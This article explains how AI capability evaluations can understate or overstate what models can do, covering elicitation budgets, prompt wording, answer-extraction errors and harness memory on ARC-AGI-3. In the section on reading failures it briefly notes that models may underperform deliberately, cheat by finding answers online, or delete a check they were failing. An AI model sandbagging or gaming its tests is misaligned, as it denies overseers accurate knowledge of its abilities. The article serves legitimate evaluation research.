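# How Reliably Evaluations Reveal AI Capabilities: Elicitation Gaps and Unrecognised Thresholds

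## What a capability test measures and what it can miss

A capability test is a set of tasks given to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find out what it can do. Such tests are also called evaluations, "evals" or benchmarks. Developers publish test results when they release a new system, companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Most of the systems researchers test today are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, then trained further to answer questions and do practical work. Common standards for these tests are recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, described consistent evaluation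 practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A test consists of tasks, a rule for scoring the answers, a model, and the conditions under which the model works. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one problem with a stated criterion of success, and a trial as one attempt at it. Testers usually run several trials because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader, which may be a short program, a person, or a second language model with a marking scheme, then scores the result. A grader that checks only the model's final message will pass a failed attempt if the message claims success. For example, an AI travel agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

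Headlines leave out the conditions of a test, which include the wording of the prompt (the text the tester gives the model), the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, and the length of the working it may write. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and testers commonly cap the number of tokens per task. Results can also depend on which company runs the model on its computers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance of an international evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that two providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

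### The model and the system around it

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To let it search files, run a program or keep a record of its earlier work, engineers surround it with a harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. (Many papers call this a scaffold.) A test of an AI agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, therefore measures the harness and the model together, and Anthropic treats the result that way.

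Someone can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples or rewards. This alters the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned, whereas prompts and tools leave them unchanged. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a mathematical paper on the limits of evaluation, points out that a tester can define the thing under test as either the bare model or the deployed system. In the first case, prompts and tool results are inputs, and fine-tuning produces a different model. In the second, the prompt template, the harness and the tools are part of the system, and changing any of them produces a different system. Either choice is legitimate, but "the model cannot do this" is ambiguous until the speaker has made one. Safety testers often count light fine-tuning as one more way of using a model, because anyone who has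 a copy of the weights can do it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when used in some feasible way, whether or not a given test shows it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (successfully displaying it).

Some researchers use a narrower definition of capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the average score stays above a baseline across many similar questions and prompts, even when the wording changes slightly. A skill that appears with only one unusual prompt would not count. This standard is sensible for choosing a product, but it is too strict for assessing misuse, since a misuser needs only one prompt that works. The wider definition is therefore better for safety questions.

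Capability differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the difference mathematical. They start from item response theory, the standard statistical account of human test results, in which the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the task, and the positive number a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. More ability always helps, but too much or too little of a tendency can spoil the result. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model picks the last and an over-cautious one picks the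 first, so both miss the best option even if their arithmetic is perfect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the rising curve with a hill-shaped one, in which success is likely only when the tendency lies within a certain range. They shifted the tendencies of six families of models in both directions and found that ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone.

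The line between skills and propensities is less sharp in practice. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that its author cannot separate the two precisely. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, and that zero counts towards the capability score like any other.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a task, through prompts, tools, computing or training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the general approach. A tester can prompt the model to plan or to break the task into parts, or give it access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. The tester can also generate several answers and keep the best, use a harness that makes the model revise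 its work step by step, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute says such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used to train the model, though this general range gives little guidance about any single task. It recommends elicitation because a tester who skips it may underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

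Sources differ on how hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities. The institute wants to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. According to NAAIMES, elicitation need not aim for the upper limit, only for a level that suits what is being measured. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for testers to aim for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach. It also acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so testers have no natural stopping point.

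An exact definition shows why the stopping place matters. Let S(m, t, e) be the score of model m on task set t under procedure e, where a procedure covers everything the tester controls: prompt, harness, tokens, number of attempts, any fine-tuning. Let B be a budget and E(B) the set of all procedures that someone could afford within it. If a test used procedure e₀, the elicitation gap is

Gap = (the highest S(m, t, e) over all e in E(B)) − S(m, t, e₀)

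In words, it is the best score reachable with a stated amount of effort, minus the score the test recorded.

Without B, the first term has no useful value. The possible procedures would include fine-tuning the model on the answer key and using a harness that forwards each task to a human expert. Either can bring almost any model to 100%. The gap would then be 100% minus the recorded score for both strong and weak models, and would carry no information about either. So B has to state the kinds of resource allowed as well as the amount: money, hours of skilled work, tokens, training examples, and whether there is access to the weights.

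A larger budget only adds procedures, so as B increases, the gap can grow but never shrink. It can also grow while B stays the same, because people invent better procedures. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Since nobody tries every procedure within the budget, a measured gap is usually too small. But it can be too large if a tester tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, because that result is partly luck. NAAIMES advises testers to tune on 70–80% of the questions, as a rule of thumb, and report the score on the rest.

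### Why a failure is harder to read than a success

A model is capable of a task if at least one feasible procedure gets it to do the task. One success is therefore enough to establish a capability, while a failure shows only that the procedure tried did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. Their example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. With a new harness from Project Naptime, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

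A success does not always show that a model has the capability being tested. Guessing on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so the evidence of capability is repeated success above chance. A model can also score too high by cheating, for example by finding the answers online or deleting the check it was failing.

A model can fail a test in many more ways. It may lack the ability, it may have misread the task, or the task may have been unclear. Anthropic cites a problem in Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work on a computer, in which the instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location. The research organisation METR found tasks in its own test where the instructions were to reach a certain score but credit was given only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models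 that ignored them. A model may also have been on the right track when it ran out of time, tokens or memory. It may have refused because its developers trained it to decline dangerous requests, and some refusals are so subtle that a tester has to read the full record of the attempt to notice them. Or it may have underperformed deliberately. Redwood Research lists this possibility alongside a more ordinary one, that a model that learned from human writing may answer as a person would when a less human method would have worked better.

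Sometimes a model scores low because the test is faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken.

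A single wrong answer is, in the words of *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Failures are stronger evidence when they form a pattern across many similar tasks, or when they persist after a tester has addressed the ordinary causes one by one. Deliberate concealment is harder to rule out. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

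### Three scores for one model

In an invented example, a tester has 100 small programs, each with one security flaw, and counts a program as solved when the model produces an input that triggers the flaw. The tester runs the same starting model under three procedures.

| Procedure | Cost for all 100 programs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One plain question per program, one attempt, no tools | $2 | 20% |
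| A harness that lets the model run the program and read its error messages, one attempt | $100 | 45% |
| The same harness, after fine-tuning on 500 solved examples from other programs, up to ten attempts | $50,000 | 70% |

Suppose the published score is the 20% and no other procedures exist. The elicitation gap is then zero with a budget of $10, 25 percentage points with $1,000, and 50 percentage points with $100,000.

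A software firm buying a model to check its own code before release needs the score from the procedure it will use. That score is 45% if the firm plans to build the harness and 20% if its staff will paste code into a chat window. The 70% score is irrelevant unless the firm will pay for the training. The firm also needs to know whether the model solves the same 45 programs on every run or a different 45 each time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

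The regulator is asking about attackers, so B is the attacker's budget. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. If the developer has published the weights and the regulator is worried about a well-funded criminal group, it should plan around 70%, which is still a lower bound because the group may know a fourth procedure. If the developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, the regulator should set the 70% aside and ask for a run that isn't in the table, with the untrained model in the harness and ten attempts, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

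For a scientist, the answer depends on what the study is about. Any row can be used to compare this model with last year's, as long as both are graded the same way and given a fair chance. That may require different prompts, because a prompt unsuited to a model reveals little about what it could do, as NAAIMES cautions. To learn where the ability comes from, the scientist needs all the rows. The score rose from 20% to 45% with no change to the weights, so the model could already reach 45% with its tools. The rise to 70% came after both training and extra attempts, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes the question of how much extra computing during a task can improve a model's performance. Answering it requires scores at a range of computing budgets.

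All three readers need to know which procedure produced a result, and published research often omits it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer, and users can often switch it on or off. Of the full-text articles on such models, 21.2% disclosed which setting the researchers had used.

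## How prompts and answer formats change scores

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change, because rewording it takes no new tools or training. A test prompt usually contains the question, instructions on how to approach it, and a required answer format, such as a single letter. It may also include worked examples, which are sample questions with answers. Researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples few-shot and one with none zero-shot.

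Any of these parts can change a score, and in early language models even the order of the examples could. When GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% (little better than chance) to 93.4%, depending on the order of the same examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues cite this result in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) as a reason to test their own method with different examples and orderings.

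### Step-by-step prompting in 2022

Worked examples in a prompt ordinarily give only a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues, then at Google, wrote eight that also included a few sentences of working before the answer, and called this chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the method raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% and that of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models scored worse because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The method helped little or not at all on problems that need only one step.

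Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a prompt could raise scores without worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final answer. The GPT-3 version's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On MultiArith, the same model scored 33.8% when given eight examples with only the answers, and 93.0% when the eight examples also showed the working.

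The score depended a good deal on the exact sentence added to the prompt. On MultiArith, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think", 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", and 18.7% when asked to reason but reach a wrong answer. A tester who asked only the plain question in early 2022 would have missed a possible gain of 61 percentage points from adding five words.

### Why written steps help

A language model produces one token at a time, using the same fixed number of layers for each. If its reply must begin with the answer, it has to finish the whole calculation before writing the first token. If it writes out steps first, it can use each intermediate result when producing later tokens, and so spread a long calculation over many passes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that this lets a model with a limited number of layers solve problems it otherwise could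 not.

One example from Wei and colleagues is a player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the second 20. When they asked LaMDA, another Google model, for an equation and an answer, it took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points, and answered 6. When it wrote out the steps, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get a total of 9.

LaMDA scored 14.3% on GSM8K when it wrote out steps before answering and 6.5% when it answered directly. Replacing the steps with a row of dots gave 6.4%, which suggests that extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. Putting the steps after the answer gave 6.1%, which suggests that the steps do more than bring up relevant knowledge. These two tests are evidence only about models from 2022, but reasoning in steps still helps a newer model. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large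 Language Models* (2026), moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to its low setting added 20.6 points on a logic task.

### Correct answers that a program marks wrong

Many tests use a short program to mark replies by searching for a pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. If a correct answer appears elsewhere or in another form, the program may reject it or read the wrong text. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) first used a program that took the last number in each reply. It would take 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)", and in a trial run it misread about 15% of replies. Number formats in other languages cause similar errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available marking program for a multilingual mathematics test that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses the full stop to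 separate thousands, so the program can turn "1.000", or one thousand, into 1.

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested a model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 12.7%, far below what guessing would earn. When they changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, it scored 54.3%. With reasoning, it scored 54.8% under the first phrase and 52.3% under the second. Step-by-step prompting therefore raised the score by 42 points or lowered it by 2, depending on which phrase asked for the answer.

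Errors in extracting answers affect some models and tests more than others, so they distort comparisons more than a uniform loss would. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed to extract 25.2% of the answers that Meta's Llama 3 8B gave on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only 0.1% of its answers on an easier science test. *ABCD* (2026) reports that a pattern modelled on the standard one for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, extracted answers from more than 95% of most models' replies but only about 70–80% of the replies from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces.

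The most extreme case comes from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to put the final answer in a box, a typesetting mark common in mathematics. A large Qwen model, asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. A strict marker fails all of these, even when the number is correct, so the study also used a lenient marker that looks for the answer itself. People checked 215 of the study's replies that the strict marker had failed and the lenient one had passed, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

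Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from how their answers were scored. They gave seven models six tests under 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when a program picked whichever option the model rated most probable. When a second language model compared the replies with the correct answer instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Their human check weakens the conclusion slightly, because average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change between right and wrong. In a sample of 50 GPQA questions, people gave Gemma 2's answers the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions.

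A model used as a grader also has a prompt. In a small experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders chose the better of two replies under two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both sets on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. Hua and colleagues asked their grader to check against a known answer, which leaves less room for disagreement than choosing the better reply.

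### Models that reason without being asked

Developers have since trained many models to reason step by step by default, and asking these models to do so now helps much less. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests. On eight models that they ran without built-in reasoning, five techniques that ask for reasoning in different ways added between 3.92 and 4.69 points, with no significant differences among the five. On four open models with built-in reasoning, none of the five changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points. The setting that controls reasoning matters more than the prompt. Switching it on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4, but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

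Ku found the same pattern on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions under three prompts: a plain question, a detailed procedure with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, which left little room for a prompt to help. But the weakest model's scores also changed little, at 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%, so high scores don't fully explain why the prompts made so little difference. Turning off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points in the two models that allowed it.

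Built-in reasoning habits also make it hard to define a "direct answer". Researchers measure the gain from step-by-step prompting by subtracting the score for direct answers, which they usually obtain by asking for them. Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open models, told not to show any working under any circumstances, still wrote at length a third of the time on GSM8K. They then forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting when compared with requested direct answers and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones. In about one in five pairs of open models, switching between the two comparisons changed which model gained more.

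Adding examples to a prompt can raise or lower scores, depending on how freely the model can answer. Five examples with bare answers lowered the 29 models' GSM8K scores by an average of 5.67 points when the models could write freely, but raised them by 2.87 points when the researchers forced short answers. The examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%, so they may stop a model from writing out working that was already helping it.

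### The Prompting Inversion

In a study published in October 2025, Khan tested whether a prompt that helps one generation of models can hold back the next. Khan gave GSM8K problems to three OpenAI models with three prompts: the bare question, an instruction to think step by step, and a prompt Khan calls Sculpting, which described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show each step, and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. All three models answered a sample of 100 problems, and GPT-5 then answered the full set of 1,317.

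| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Restrictive rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The restrictive prompt was the best of the three for both older models. On GPT-5 it scored 2.36 points lower than plain step-by-step prompting and no better than the question alone. Khan calls this the Prompting Inversion and uses the models' replies to explain it. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice, and the restrictive prompt's ban on outside knowledge prevented that mistake. GPT-5 took the same ban too literally. In another problem, a lemonade stand sold 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and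 20 more "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 replied that Tuesday's price was ambiguous and that it could not determine the total.

The GPT-5 half of the inversion has stronger support than the GPT-4o half. The gap on GPT-5 is 31 problems out of 1,317, which is more than chance would usually produce. The advantage is four problems out of 100 on GPT-4o and two on GPT-4o-mini, which could easily be luck. Khan ran each problem once per prompt and gives no confidence intervals. All the models come from one company, and the only test is a saturated one, on which GPT-5 gets 94% right with no instructions. The restrictive prompt also combines several rules, so readers cannot tell which of them lowered the score. The study is good evidence that testers should try a simple prompt alongside an elaborate one when they move to a new model, but weak evidence for Khan's broader idea that the best prompt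 gets simpler as models improve.

### Where wording still matters

On clear questions with one right answer, prompt wording now changes reasoning models' scores by a point or two. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, gives the standard deviation of scores across varied prompts for three open reasoning models, which ranged from 0.31 to 1.91 points on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

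Damaged or cluttered text has a larger effect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from established tests without changing the correct answers. They checked a sample of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy from any version of it, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

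| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.49 points | 9.32 points |
| Stray characters before and after the text | 1.87 points | 0.77 points |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.56 points | 4.75 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 points | 5.66 points |

Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 had little room to reason, so its column probably overstates the trouble it would have at full effort. But reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with the wording changes that lowered scores most, its average drop shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Among six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its rank.

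Prompt wording also affects scores on tasks that call for judgement. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares 58 prompts for scoring the quality of academic research with six models, and checks the scores against a reference standard. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. For Llama 4 Scout and Magistral, however, a few prompts produced scores that agreed with the standard much better than the rest, so a tester who tried only one of the other prompts would have underrated both models.

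## How tools and memory around a model change scores

Rewording a clear question now changes a reasoning model's score by a point or two. On a task that takes hundreds of steps, changing the harness (the software around the model) can change the score much more, because the harness controls what the model can see at each step. In September 2026, one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games, mainly because the harnesses handled memory differently.

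### One turn of an agent's loop

An agent observes, reasons, acts and stores in a loop. Suppose it is playing an unfamiliar game in which a door stays open only while a block rests on a red tile. On turn 40, the harness sends the model the current board. The model reasons that the block might hold the door open and replies with the move "left". The harness carries out the move, the block slides onto the tile and the door opens. The harness then stores some record of the turn.

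The harness can lose information at every step. It may send only the final board and leave out the animation that showed what moved. It may misread the reply when it extracts a command from the model's text. It may also save the reply but not the private reasoning that came before it. On a later turn, the model then gets a board with a block on a tile and an open door, but no record of how it had connected the two. It has to work out the rule again and may waste moves doing so.

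Long tasks create a further problem because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes accessed information, which is in the window when the model replies, from accessible information, such as notes in a file, which the model can reach only through a tool. Some windows now hold a million tokens or more, but long inputs are expensive and models tend to use them less well. When the record of a task grows too long, a harness can drop the oldest part, replace that part with a summary (called compaction), or keep everything in a file for the model to search. A summary may omit a detail that the model needs 200 moves later.

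### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The clearest evidence on these choices comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

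The score rewards players who learn in few moves. For one level, let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the agent took. The level score is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

and an unfinished level scores zero. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason and use tools for free. The score for a game with n levels gives later levels more weight:

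(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The weighted share of levels completed caps the score for each game, so an agent cannot make up for an unfinished level by using fewer actions on the others. For example, an agent might finish four levels of a six-level game, matching the baseline number of actions on the first two and taking twice as many on the next two. Its score for that game would be (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 21, or about 23%, although it finished two thirds of the levels. The final score is the average over all games.

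For the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by how few actions they used and took the one in the upper middle, such as the third of five, ignoring anyone who got stuck. A score of 100% therefore means using no more actions than a typical successful player on every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games means that some people finished each one. OpenAI later estimated from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

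The games come in three sets. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. Another 55 games are semi-private, which the foundation uses to test models that run on their developers' computers, and 55 more are fully private and reserved for a competition. The foundation deliberately made the public games easier and keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. When the test came out, the best official score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

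### What the official harness threw away

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so its researchers read some of the model's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to two features of the official harness.

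The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The official prompt included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", but the private reasoning was not part of the reply. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A board written with one character per cell takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold about 42 boards at most.

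OpenAI reran the public games with two general settings turned on in its API, the service through which outside software sends requests to a model. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other used compaction instead of dropping old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI reports one score for both changes together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

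OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it tested only the 25 easier games in the public set. Its comparison of the two runs is still sound because both used the same model and games. Comparisons with other models' official scores are less sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% from the public set with an official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% officially, so the choice of set alone can make a large difference.

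### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set with two harnesses of its own. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each reasoning-effort setting. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

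| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

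This result is stronger than OpenAI's in July because the organisation that made the test ran both harnesses on games that are not public. The elicitation gap is also unusual, because a tester who used only the Standard harness would have missed 37.2 points and spent about $7,300 more.

Reasoning effort greatly affects the score under the Standard harness but hardly matters under the Provider Adapter. With no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at full effort under the Standard harness. If the "none" setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, the adapter's 61.5-point gain at that setting can't come from preserving it, which is the simplest explanation of the gap. The gain may instead come from how the adapter preserves the rest of the record. ARC Prize does not separate the two effects.

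The scoring rule makes the gap harder to interpret. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing others. Unfinished levels are the likelier explanation, because ARC Prize reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game.

Under the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it learned the games faster than people did. But its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

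OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% as a headline result. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own earlier coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain of 55 points. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

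By November several models were close to the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model got this score with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
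| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's list does not include the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that score is well above the model's Standard score, so it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra is 2.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in one column and 10.9 points behind in the other.

### One interface for all, or each model as deployed

ARC Prize argues for a minimal interface partly because a designer who has seen the games can put the right strategy into the harness, and the score then reflects the designer's intelligence. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the whole public set. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% without a harness to 97.1% with one on a variant of one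 game, but scored 0.0% both ways on another game. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. It wants to test models as it tests people, with no prior knowledge of the games, and under the same conditions for every company.

OpenAI answers that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their reasoning across turns and runs them that way in its own products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions few OpenAI users will encounter. On this view, the minimal interface is also a design choice, and it suits some models badly. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, using the same setup for every model put GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage.

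The foundation's evidence does not really count against OpenAI's two settings, because the harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another was built with knowledge of the test, whereas compaction contains no knowledge of any game. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, accepted this distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the test but called general settings fair if they are "available to all API users" and testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

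The comparison with people also favours keeping the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize says its human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code. But they remembered what they had been thinking on the previous move, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test.

The Standard harness is still useful because it tests how well a model chooses what to write down, which is a skill of its own. It also still separates the leading models, which now differ by only 2.5 points under the Provider Adapter. However, its scores do not establish an upper limit on what a model can do. ARC Prize now allows both conditions in its testing policy and has said it will report both with clear labels.

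### When a harness reveals ability and when it supplies it

A harness that keeps a model's reasoning returns only what the model produced. Other harnesses add something from outside, such as a calculator, a search program or an expert's instructions. Whether the result counts as the model's ability depends on what the harness added.

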